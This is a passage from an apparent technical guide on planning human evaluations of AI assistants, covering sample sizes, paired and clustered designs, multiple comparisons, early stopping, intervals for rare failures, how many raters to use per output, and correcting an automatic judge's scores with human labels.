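For each prompt, the team subtracts B's label from A's. The result is 1 on 10% of prompts, −1 on 5% and 0 on the rest, so the mean is 0.05. Its variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and

N = 2.80² × 0.1475 / 0.05² ≈ 460 prompts.

That is 920 labels instead of 2,180, or about $4,800 instead of $11,400. Pairing helps because some prompts are harder than others for both assistants. If the assistants answer separate sets of prompts, A may look worse just because it got more of the hard ones. When they share prompts, the difficulty of the set affects both scores and cancels out in the difference. In Miller's notation, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two models' scores.

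| Prompts on which the verdicts differ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 306 |
| 15% | 463 |
| 25% | 776 |
| 35% | 1,090 |

At 35% the saving is gone, because the verdicts would differ that often if A's and B's results on a prompt were unrelated. The team can estimate the share of prompts with differing verdicts from a pilot or from earlier versions of the assistants. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that agreement between question-answering models on one set of questions predicted their agreement on another almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). Human labels are less predictable, because differences between raters also make verdicts differ. A pilot of 50 prompts would measure a 15% share only to within about 10 percentage points, so it is prudent to budget for 25%.

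The analysis also has to account for the pairing. If the team collects 460 shared prompts but calculates the standard error as though the two sets of outputs came from different prompts, its chance of detecting A's lead falls from 80% to about 41%.

### Several outputs from one prompt or topic

All these formulas assume that outputs are independent. Five answers to the same prompt are not, because a hard prompt tends to spoil all five. If m outputs share a prompt and the correlation between their labels is ρ, the variance of the pass rate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

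design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The variance of a sum of m labels from the same prompt contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance, which gives a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 400 outputs are five answers to each of 80 prompts and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 400 labels then give about as much precision as 182 independent ones, and the margin of error is ±5.8 points instead of ±3.9.

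*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer sources in automatically graded tests, to which the same arithmetic applies. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 maths problems built from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Results on coding tasks from the same software project were much less correlated (ρ was about 0.04), but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

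The usual correction is a clustered standard error. For each prompt, the team adds up how far its labels are from the overall pass rate, then squares these totals, sums them over all prompts, takes the square root and divides by N:

clustered standard error = √(Σ over prompts (Σ over outputs (y − pass rate))²) / N.

When every prompt has the same number of outputs, this amounts to treating each prompt's pass rate as a single observation. For a paired comparison, y is the difference between A's and B's labels. If prompts share a topic or source document, that is the cluster. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on another reading test. The 2026 analysis in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles paraphrased questions differently,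 by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

Neither remedy works with only a few clusters, because they contain too little information about how much clusters differ. When Qiu resampled whole templates or projects, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two projects and never with one. Estimating ρ from other data and widening the simple interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect restored coverage to between 93% and 98%.

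It is usually better to label one output from each of many prompts than several outputs from each of fewer prompts. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, and taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The extra answers are worthwhile when grading is free. But a team that pays for each label could grade one answer to each of 1,980 questions with the same number of labels, and detect a difference of 4.2 points.

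### Many models at once

Comparing every pair of four models takes six tests. If all four models are equally good and the team tests each pair at the 5% level, it may well find a false winner. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports a 26% chance of at least one false positive for six independent tests, and about 19% in a simulation where the pairs shared models.

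The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, each difference must be significant at 0.83%, which raises the 1.96 in the power calculation to 2.64 and the number of shared prompts from about 460 to 710. The required number of items grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), 40 comparisons multiply it by about 2.1. This can still be more items than a test has. Among ten pairs of leaderboard models that were two to five points apart, the test was too small to separate four pairs before the correction and six after it.

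Holm's method gives the same protection and never needs more items. The team sorts its p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good) from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5%/6, the next with 5%/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A team only screening models for a closer look can use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of the team's claims that are false.

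Making fewer comparisons also reduces the number of prompts needed. If the team only wants to know whether any of three new versions beats the current one, it has three comparisons instead of six and needs about 620 prompts. It has to choose the three comparisons before it sees the results, because picking the three most promising pairs afterwards is the same as testing all six.

### Looking before labelling is finished

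Labels arrive over days or weeks, so a team can check results early, but stopping as soon as one assistant is significantly ahead makes a false positive more likely. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the team tests for a difference after each fifth of the labels and stops if it finds one. Its chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%, because it runs up to five tests instead of one. Card and colleagues point out that with unlimited checks and labels, anyone can eventually get a significant result.

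A team that plans its checks in advance can use a stricter threshold to correct for checking more than once. With five evenly spaced checks, requiring significance at 1.6% each time keeps the overall rate of false positives at 5%. The full study then needs up to 23% more prompts, or about 570 instead of 460, but it can end much sooner if the lead is large.

A team that wants to check its results whenever it likes needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid together at every sample size. As *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an ordinary interval's guarantee holds only at a number of queries fixed beforehand. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones, at best about one and a half times as wide with one standard construction. *CELEUS* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations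 with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) try to recover some of the lost precision with automatic scores. Human labels tend to arrive in batches, so a few planned checks are probably the better choice for them.

Another option is to stop labeling when the interval is narrow enough, regardless of which system is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this with Bayesian intervals, whose interpretation does not depend on the stopping rule. The items must be labeled in random order, because otherwise the early ones may be easier than the rest. A team that stops as soon as a Bayesian interval excludes zero can still declare false winners more than 5% of the time.

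### When failures are rare

If raters find no harmful outputs among 300, the true rate may still be above zero. If a share p of outputs is harmful, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent outputs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p = 0.99%, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 1%. When none of N outputs is harmful, the limit is approximately 3/N, which is known as the rule of three.

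*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to public safety tests. Finding no harm in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, and finding none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. If a model produces harm once in 1,000 prompts on average, a 313-prompt test has a 73% chance of finding none. Reducing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts.

A single harmful output among 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and a team that finds one needs 473 outputs in total to show a rate below 1%. Clustering can raise the limit much further. If the 300 outputs are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and the prompt alone decides whether an answer is harmful, the team has only 30 independent observations, and the limit is 9.5% even when no output is harmful. The limit also applies only to harm that raters would recognise, on prompts like those in the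 sample. It does not cover attackers who search for prompts that produce harmful outputs.

Comparing two rare rates takes even more labels. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, the team would need about 4,700 outputs from each version on separate prompts.

### Small samples and rates near 0% or 100%

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem. The average of many independent labels roughly follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, but this approximation fails with few labels or a pass rate near 0% or 100%. If raters accept all 20 outputs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the pass rate is known exactly. If they accept 19, the interval's upper end is 105%.

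Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using these intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated tests with known pass rates and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. At N = 100, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed labels, also fell short of 95%.

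They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate p̂, it is

(p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))) / (1 + z²/N).

The Bayesian interval starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. After s acceptances among N outputs, the rate follows a Beta(s + 1, N − s + 1) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. Standard statistical software calculates both.

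| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 accepted | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 0 of 300 harmful | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 320 of 400 accepted | 76.1% to 83.9% | 75.8% to 83.6% | 75.8% to 83.6% |

The upper limits for 0 of 300 are slightly above 1% because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

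The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the normal approximation. They accept that the approximation works for tests with thousands of items but give no exact cut-off. There is little reason to look for one, since the alternatives take no extra effort and give nearly the same answer at N = 400. The choice of method matters more for small paired or clustered studies, where the Wilson interval does not apply and only Bayesian models designed for such data had the right coverage.

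### How large human evaluations are

Few published studies come near the sample sizes that these calculations require. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 language-processing papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. Samples ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170, and 15% of papers did not give a number. Only 9% reported any statistical measure such as a confidence interval, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

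Earlier samples were smaller. Card and colleagues examined 117 rating-scale comparisons from a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. Their simulations suggested that the most common design, three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale (0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5) when ratings were as variable as in most of their datasets. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) also cites a median of 100 texts. The two surveys cover different kinds of study, so the rise from 100 to 170 may not be a real trend. An increase of that size would shrink the standard error by only 23%.

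The table gives the smallest gap between A's and B's pass rates that a study has an 80% chance of detecting if A's pass rate is 80% and B's is lower. The figures for shared prompts apply when the verdicts on A and B differ on 15% of those prompts.

| Outputs per assistant | Separate prompts | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 170 | 13 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 7.5 points | 4.8 points |
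| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 3.4 points |

With 170 outputs from each assistant, the team would detect A's five-point lead about 20% of the time on separate prompts and 40% on shared ones. Studies of real systems have found similarly low power. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), which compared summarisation systems, power for small differences was about 0.20 with 100 examples and 0.50 with 500. For translation, *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) calculated that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgements, even with perfect raters. A difference that small may not matter to users, so the team should base N on the smallest gap that would change its choice.

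A small study can also mislead when it finds a significant difference. With 100 outputs from each assistant on separate prompts, the standard error is 5.9 points, so only a measured gap of 11.6 points or more is significant. Because A's true lead is five points, the team would have about a 14% chance of a significant result. In any significant result in A's favor, the measured lead would be more than twice the true one.

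## How many raters per output, and who rates what

A team that can afford 600 labels could put one label on each of 600 outputs or ten on each of 60. The better choice depends on what the team wants to estimate, what an output costs to prepare and how many people give the labels.

### The three parts of the variance

The label that rater j gives item i is the sum of four terms:

yᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

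Here μ is the target, the average judgement over all outputs and raters. The term bᵢ is how much more acceptable item i is than the average item, and rⱼ is how much more lenient rater j is than the average rater. The remainder, eᵢⱼ, includes slips and a rater's dislike of a particular output. The terms bᵢ, rⱼ and eᵢⱼ have variances σ_b², σ_r² and σ_e². Two raters can differ on the same item because of r or e, so the within-item variance σ_w² is σ_r² + σ_e².

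Suppose R raters share the N × K labels equally. The mean score then averages N item terms, R rater terms and N × K leftover terms. The terms are independent, so their variances add:

variance of the mean = σ_b² / N + σ_r² / R + σ_e² / (N × K).

If a different person gives every label, R equals N × K and the last two parts merge into σ_w² / (N × K).

### One label per output is best for a mean

Take that last case, and fix the total number of labels at T. Then N is T / K, and the variance becomes

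(K × σ_b² + σ_w²) / T.

This grows with K, so one label per output is best if outputs cost nothing.

At a pass rate of 80%, the variance of a single label is 0.16. Suppose 0.04 of it lies between items and 0.12 within them. With 600 labels, the standard error is:

| Labels per output (K) | Outputs (N) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 200 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 120 | 2.3 points |
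| 10 | 60 | 2.9 points |

A pilot with several raters per output is enough to estimate both variances. Suppose five people label each of 50 outputs. The team calculates the variance among the five labels on each output (dividing by four, not five) and averages the results to get the within-item variance, σ_w². The variance of the 50 output averages overestimates σ_b² because it includes a fifth of σ_w², so the team subtracts that amount. If the averages have a variance of 0.064 and σ_w² is 0.12, then σ_b² is 0.064 − 0.12 / 5 = 0.04.

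### When outputs cost money

With a cost c_item for each item and c_label for each label, a budget B buys N = B / (c_item + K × c_label) items. Putting this into the variance gives

(σ_b² + σ_w² / K) × (c_item + K × c_label) / B.

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms, and only two of them depend on K: K × σ_b² × c_label, which rises with K, and σ_w² × c_item / K, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

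best K = √((σ_w² / σ_b²) × (c_item / c_label)).

Suppose an expert spends $60 worth of time building each task and a label costs $5.21, as in the earlier budget. With the variances above, the best K is √(3 × 11.5), or 5.9. A budget of $10,000 then gives:

| K | Outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 132 | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 109 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 89 | 2.4 points |

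Values of K close to the best one work nearly as well, so a rough estimate of the variances is enough. If a prompt from a user log costs 10 cents, the formula gives 0.24, which means K = 1. A second label is worth buying only when the product under the square root is more than 2. With these variances, that happens only when an output costs more than two-thirds as much as a label.

The same formula works for comparing A with B on shared prompts if you plug in the variances of the difference between their labels. Sharing prompts cancels much of the variation between items but not the noise in individual labels, so the best K is often higher for a comparison than for a single pass rate. If prompts cost nothing, the best K is still 1.

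A team can also run out of prompts. Messing planned a budget for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language models, with no human raters. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the plan was to add questions until all 200 were used and then switch to new wordings of the prompt. A plan limited to adding questions stopped improving once all 200 were used. Likewise, a team with only 200 suitable prompts should label each one once before paying for second labels.

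### Too few raters

The rater part of the variance, σ_r² / R, contains neither N nor K. Suppose raters' leniency has a standard deviation of 8 points, so σ_r² is 0.0064 and σ_e² is 0.1136.

| Outputs | Labels per output | Raters | Labels in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 5 | 600 | 3.9 points |
| 600 | 5 | 5 | 3,000 | 3.7 points |
| 6,000 | 1 | 5 | 6,000 | 3.6 points |
| 600 | 1 | 40 | 600 | 2.0 points |
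| 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 | 1.6 points |

With five raters, the standard error can't fall below 3.6 points however many labels they give, because the team has sampled only five people's standards. Spreading the original 600 labels over 40 people reduces the error far more than paying the same five for ten times as many labels, but each new rater adds the cost of training and a qualification test.

Having the same people judge both assistants cancels out how lenient each rater is, but their tastes can still skew the comparison. A rater who likes short answers may favour assistant A every time if its answers are shorter, and only adding more raters will average that out.

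### The proof for two classifiers

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) also recommends one label per item, but for a different task. A team wants to choose the better of two programs that sort items into two classes, such as toxic and not toxic. Every item has a correct answer, and each rater gives it with the same probability, which is above one half. The team uses the majority vote of K raters as the answer key for each item and picks the program that matches it more often. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, the team is most likely to pick the better program when K = 1.

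As with pass rates, wrong labels shrink the measured gap to 2q − 1 times the true gap. Voting restores part of it but uses up labels that could have gone to new items. A standard bound on the chance of picking the wrong program depends on the number of items times the square of the measured gap. Three labels per item therefore pay off only if voting multiplies the gap by more than √3, or 1.73. A vote among three raters is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, so it multiplies the gap by

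(2(3q² − 2q³) − 1) / (2q − 1) = 1 + 2q(1 − q).

Suppose raters give binary labels, each is correct with probability q, and their errors are independent. Replacing one rater's label with the majority vote of three then multiplies the measured gap between two models by at most 1.5. At q = 0.9 the factor is 1.18, which turns a measured gap of 4 points into 4.7. Using the same number of labels to rate three times as many items once each would reduce the standard error by a factor of √3, which makes the 4-point gap as easy to detect as a gap of 6.9 points on the original items.

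The calculation doesn't prove the result, because it compares upper limits on the error, and the limit could be looser for one design than for the other. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the rate at which the chance of a wrong pick shrinks as the sample grows. The proof covers only large budgets, so for smaller ones Dorner and Hardt calculated the exact probabilities in nearly five billion configurations, and one label per item was consistently best. They also assume that raters are equally accurate on every item, which favours voting, because a vote improves the labels less when accuracy varies a lot between items.

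They allow some exceptions:

- The team wants to know a program's exact accuracy, not just which program is better. Single labels keep the ranking but distort each accuracy, as they do a pass rate.
- New items are expensive.
- Raters make more mistakes on the items that the better program gets right. This could happen if the worse program had learned from part of the test set, including its wrong labels. One label per item may then pick the wrong winner, and a bigger test makes that more likely.
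- Raters' accuracy varies much more between items where the worse program is right.

Dorner and Hardt still advise collecting several labels on a small sample first, to find unclear instructions. They leave open what happens with more than two classes, or when a team buys a third label only if the first two disagree.

### Outputs that raters judge directly

In a classifier test, both programs are scored against the same label for each item. When they give the same answer, a wrong label affects both scores equally and doesn't change the comparison. Assistants A and B write different texts, so each output needs its own label. If both outputs are good but one is mislabeled, it wrongly appears worse than the other. Voting among raters removes many of these false differences, so it is more useful here than in the classifier test.

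Suppose each output really is acceptable or unacceptable, each label is right 90% of the time, and A's true lead is five points. The power calculation for shared prompts gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting the lead:

| Prompts where only one of the two outputs is acceptable | One label per output | Three labels and a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,690 labels | 3,920 labels |
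| 5% | 2,060 labels | 2,040 labels |

Collecting one label per output is clearly better than voting among several labels when comparing two assistants that often succeed on different prompts. It has no advantage when comparing two versions of one assistant that differ on few prompts, and voting is better when the versions are even more similar.

Direct labelling can also break the assumption that raters' mistakes do not favour the worse system. In the earlier example, raters agree on every output from A but split 75–25 on every output from B, and most people accept all of B's outputs but only 80% of A's. With one label per output, A's expected score is 80% and B's is 75%, so labelling more outputs makes the team more confident in the wrong ranking. Taking the majority of three labels per output raises B's expected score to 84%, which puts it ahead.

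These complications do not arise when the goal is to estimate the average judgement. The variance formula does not require labels to be correct, so one label per output (K = 1) is still best for estimating a mean, as long as outputs are cheap.

### Rankings that repeat

Dorner and Hardt's argument is mathematical, but Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested the same question on real labels in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators used the MQM scheme to mark errors in 15 systems' English-to-German translations and 13 systems' English-to-Chinese translations of 181 documents. For each document, the same three people rated every system's translation. This produced nearly 140,000 ratings of segments, each usually a sentence long.

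The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a ranking repeats. Their measure, the stable ranking probability, is the share of stable pairs among pairs of simulated studies with the same design. A pair is stable if every significant difference in the first study points the same way in the second, even if it is not significant there. This is a strict test, but Riley and colleagues also tried about a dozen other measures, which all led to the same advice.

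For a fixed number of ratings, one rating per translation gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. This is probably because raters who disagree about one document can still largely agree about which systems are better. The average rank correlation between two raters' orderings of the systems was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, but 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents both had rated.

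A design could produce a stable ranking that is wrong. The raters were also experts who regularly mark such errors. The study had only three ratings per translation, so it could not test designs with ten or more. Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks may have a different balance of noise. Still, this study is the closest available evidence for teams that rank language models by directly judging their outputs.

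### Assigning raters to outputs

The same study shows that who rates what can matter as much as how many labels the team buys. Rankings were most stable when one person rated all the systems' translations of a document. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater one translation from every system, but of different documents, was usually less effective. This assignment cancels out a rater's general leniency, but not their strictness about a particular kind of text.

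If three raters judge all of A's outputs and three others judge all of B's, then by the variance formula, rater leniency alone gives the difference between A's and B's scores a standard error of √(2 × 0.0064 / 3), or 6.5 points. This is larger than A's five-point lead, and having the same raters judge more outputs will not reduce it.

Raters should also do similar amounts of work. On many platforms, fast workers can take as many tasks as they like. If one of five raters gives 60% of the labels and the others give 10% each, the rater part of the variance is σ_r² × (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.4σ_r², the same as with 2.5 raters who have equal shares.

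Riley and colleagues recommend giving raters equal workloads, but their evidence is mixed. Equal workloads made the German rankings more stable and the Chinese rankings less stable. The Chinese raters agreed closely on the overall ranking but less on single documents, so studies that relied on one rater for many documents tended to reach the same result whichever rater they used. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to excessive noise in the ratings of single documents, and they advise clearer guidelines and training along with equal workloads. The case for equal workloads is stronger for a team that wants to represent the public, because a stable ranking that came mostly from one rater would still mostly reflect that person's opinion.

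Normalising can correct for strictness after the ratings are in. The usual method converts each score to

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation,

so every rater has the same average and the same spread. This gave Riley and colleagues a small to modest gain when one person rated all the systems' translations and workloads were equal. The gain was larger when assignment was unrestricted or workloads were very uneven, so normalising is mainly useful for rescuing a study with a poor assignment.

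Normalising each rater's scores can also erase a real difference between assistants. If one person rates only A and another rates only B, both assistants get an average of zero. Normalising works only if raters see a similar mix of outputs. A normalised score is also no longer a pass rate, so a team that has to report what share of outputs people accept should keep the original labels.

### The case for ten or more raters

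Other studies recommend many raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest number of human reference labels needed to tell two models apart. For every dataset tested, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, almost always with more than ten per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough.

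The advice depends on the metric. *Forest vs Tree* measures accuracy as the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human label. Total variation compares the full distributions of model answers and human labels. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the raters' shares for each label, so 0 means identical shares.

Measuring a distance like this takes many raters because small panels give a distorted picture of opinion. Suppose people split 60–40 on an item and a perfect model predicts exactly 60–40. Compared with one human label, the model will seem to be off by 48 points on average. With five labels it will seem to be off by 17 points, and with 100 labels by 4. Adding items doesn't help because this error is always positive, so it doesn't cancel out.

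The study used a simulator, since no dataset has enough labels to try every combination of N and K. It works as follows:

1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, describing how labels vary within and between items.
2. Draw N artificial items, with K human labels for each.
3. Draw K responses to each item for model A from the same distribution as the human labels, which makes A ideal. Draw K responses for model B from a distorted version.
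4. Score both models against the human labels.
5. Repeat this many times, and do the same with A's and B's responses mixed together. Comparing the two sets of results gives a p-value for the gap.

A is better by construction, so a good design should produce a small p-value. The table shows the cheapest designs that brought the p-value down to 5% in the 2025 preprint of *Forest vs Tree*. The last column is the number of labels divided by K.

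| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Items in the total-variation design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, K = 1 | 1,000 labels, K = 120 | 8 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 labels, K = 1 | 500 labels, K = 80 | 6 |
| Offensive comments (D3code) | 2,500 labels, K = 2 | 1,000 labels, K = 140 | 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 labels, K = 1 | 250 labels, K = 40 | 6 |
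| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 labels, K = 100 | 250 labels, K = 240 | 1 |

The last column is a reason for caution, because a team can learn almost nothing about how models behave on other text from eight comments, let alone one tweet. Such a small comparison works in the simulator because a single rule distorts B's answers throughout. Real models tend to fail on only some prompts, and eight items would miss most of those failures.

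The preprint also includes an example, modelled on the toxicity data, that shows what happens as 2,500 labels go to fewer and fewer items:

| Labels per item | Items | Simulations where A won on accuracy | Simulations where A won on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

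Accuracy gets steadily worse, probably in part because the models often tie when there are few items. On total variation, 250 labels per item did hardly better than one, and designs with 5 to 25 raters did worst. The two metrics are identical with one label and one response per item, since the model either matches the person or doesn't. In this example, a team gains nothing by moving from one rater to ten unless it wants the label distribution for its own sake.

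### P-values, intervals and distorted models

A team that wants a narrow confidence interval should usually use fewer raters per item than one that wants a small p-value. At the budgets in the first table, the preprint's intervals for accuracy were narrowest with one label per item on all five datasets. For total variation, intervals were narrowest with one to eight labels per item, while p-values were smallest with 40 to 240. For "Wins", the share of items on which A is closer to the people than B is, intervals were narrowest with one label per item, while p-values were smallest with anywhere from 1 to 80. The exception was Kullback-Leibler divergence, another distance between distributions, whose intervals were narrowest with 80 to 100 labels per item.

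The two criteria can conflict because K changes both the size of the measured gap and its uncertainty. For total variation, the gap and its uncertainty generally grew as K increased. A large gap with a wide interval can be statistically significant but still be a poor estimate of how much better A is.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, make a still stronger case for many raters. They simulated ratings on a scale, based on seven datasets, and found that 5 to 10 responses per item were too few for many common metrics. Their main metric was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human raters' mean rating. With 1,000 items, at least 25 raters per item were needed to show a significant difference on this metric. At a medium level of distortion, the design that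 needed the fewest labels used 100 raters per item on six of the seven datasets, and the total ranged from 2,000 labels for toxic comments to 100,000 for tweets about Brexit.

The way Homan and colleagues distort model B explains much of this. They shift its ratings of each item by a random amount, as often up as down, so over many items B's average rating is nearly the same as A's. B differs only in its errors on individual items, and detecting those requires knowing each item's rating precisely. Because the means hardly differ, the result is consistent with the advice to use one label per item when estimating a mean.

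Homan and colleagues conclude that, for the Wins metric, adding items helps more than adding raters. Their detailed results fit this poorly. At the same level of distortion, the best number of raters per item (K) for Wins was also 100 on six of the seven datasets, though it fell on most datasets when the distortion was larger.

Both simulators have further limits:

- K sets the number of responses from each model as well as the number of human labels, so part of the gain from a high K may come from sampling the models more often. For a language model, extra responses are much cheaper than extra raters.
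- Homan and colleagues chose the shapes of their distributions by eye, and had too few labels per item to check how opinions on a single item vary.
- The researchers behind *Forest vs Tree* did not test other kinds of distortion, and had no budget to check the results on newly collected labels.
- Both treat labels on different items as independent, although in practice one person labels many items.

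Homan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a version of their method for outputs that people rate directly. It drops the reference labels and simulates only the ratings each model receives. If the metric were the difference in mean ratings, the variance formula would again favour one rater per output (K = 1).

### Keeping track of who gave each label

In a follow-up from May 2026, Pandita and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. They resampled real labels instead of drawing from fitted distributions, and kept each rater's labels together. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled all 20 comments in a batch, so they resampled whole batches, then comments and raters within them.

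| Metric, toxicity data | Ignoring who gave each label | Keeping batches and their raters together |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500 labels, K = 1 | 2,500 labels, K = 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 500 labels, K = 9 | 1,000 labels, K = 20 |

The number of labels needed for accuracy rose fivefold, while the best number of raters per comment stayed at one. The increase was also fivefold, from 1,000 to 5,000 labels, when model B was less distorted. The researchers tried only a few budget sizes, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller or larger. A team that plans its study as if every label came from a different person may still buy far too few labels.

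When the metric was accuracy, a single rater was not always the cheapest choice. The cheapest design used 40 raters per conversation on DICES and 100 on D3code, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had found one and two, respectively. The studies distort model B differently and resample different things, and the results do not show which difference is responsible. So the advice to use one label for accuracy is less settled than Dorner and Hardt's proof suggests, at least where people disagree a lot.

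For DICES, keeping track of raters also raised the best K for mean absolute error from 40 to 100. Every rater in that dataset labels every conversation, so K is also the total number of raters, and including more people means raising K. A team designing a new study can choose the number of raters and the number of labels per output separately. If 100 raters each label different outputs, the team samples 100 people's standards while paying for only one label per output.

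### Choosing K for a target

Most of the conflict between these studies disappears once the target is clear.

| What the team wants to know | Score | Labels per output |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable are the outputs on average? | Mean | 1, or the cost formula if outputs are expensive |
| Which model is correct more often? | Pass rate or accuracy | Usually 1; perhaps 3 for nearly identical models |
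| What share of outputs would most people accept? | Majority vote | At least 3, and many more if opinion is closely split |
| Does a model predict how opinions are spread? | Distance between label distributions | More than 10, on enough items to represent real use |
| How divided are people about one particular output? | Its label distribution | About 50 for a standard error of 7 points |

The team comparing A and B wants the public's average judgement, and its prompts are cheap, so it should collect one label per output. If it expects the verdicts to differ on 25% of prompts, it needs about 800 prompts. It could hire 40 people and have each one label both assistants' answers to 20 prompts, shown in random order, for a total of 1,600 labels.

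Suppose the preference for A over B has a standard deviation of 5 points across people. The standard error of the difference is then 1.9 points with 40 raters, and would be 2.8 points with five. To account for this variation between raters, the team should calculate a clustered standard error that treats each rater's 20 prompts as one cluster.

Four more people can label both answers to 50 of the prompts, for another 400 labels. The team can use these to measure how much raters disagree and to estimate the variances needed to choose K next time. When calculating the pass rates, the team should average the five labels on each of those outputs, so that the 50 prompts count no more than the rest.

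## Using an automatic judge to reduce human labelling

An automatic judge labels outputs far more cheaply than people do. If each judgement costs one cent, 2,000 of them cost $20, about as much as four human labels in the earlier budget. But a judge can be too generous or too strict, and using it on more outputs makes the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

A team can use an automatic judge to save some human labelling and still measure what people think. The judge labels every output, people label a random sample of them, and the team uses the human labels to correct the judge's average. Many teams instead check that the judge agrees with people on some convenient items, then discard the human labels and report only the judge's scores. Kim criticises this practice in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, partly because agreement can be high on one kind of item and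 low on another.

### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose raters and a judge both label a random 100 of assistant A's outputs:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Rater rejects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge accepts 84 outputs and the raters accept 80, so the judge is four points too generous. It also labels another 2,000 of A's outputs and accepts 86% of them. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, takes off the four points and estimates a pass rate of 82%. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula:

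estimate = mean judge label on the N extra outputs + mean of (human label − judge label) on the n shared outputs.

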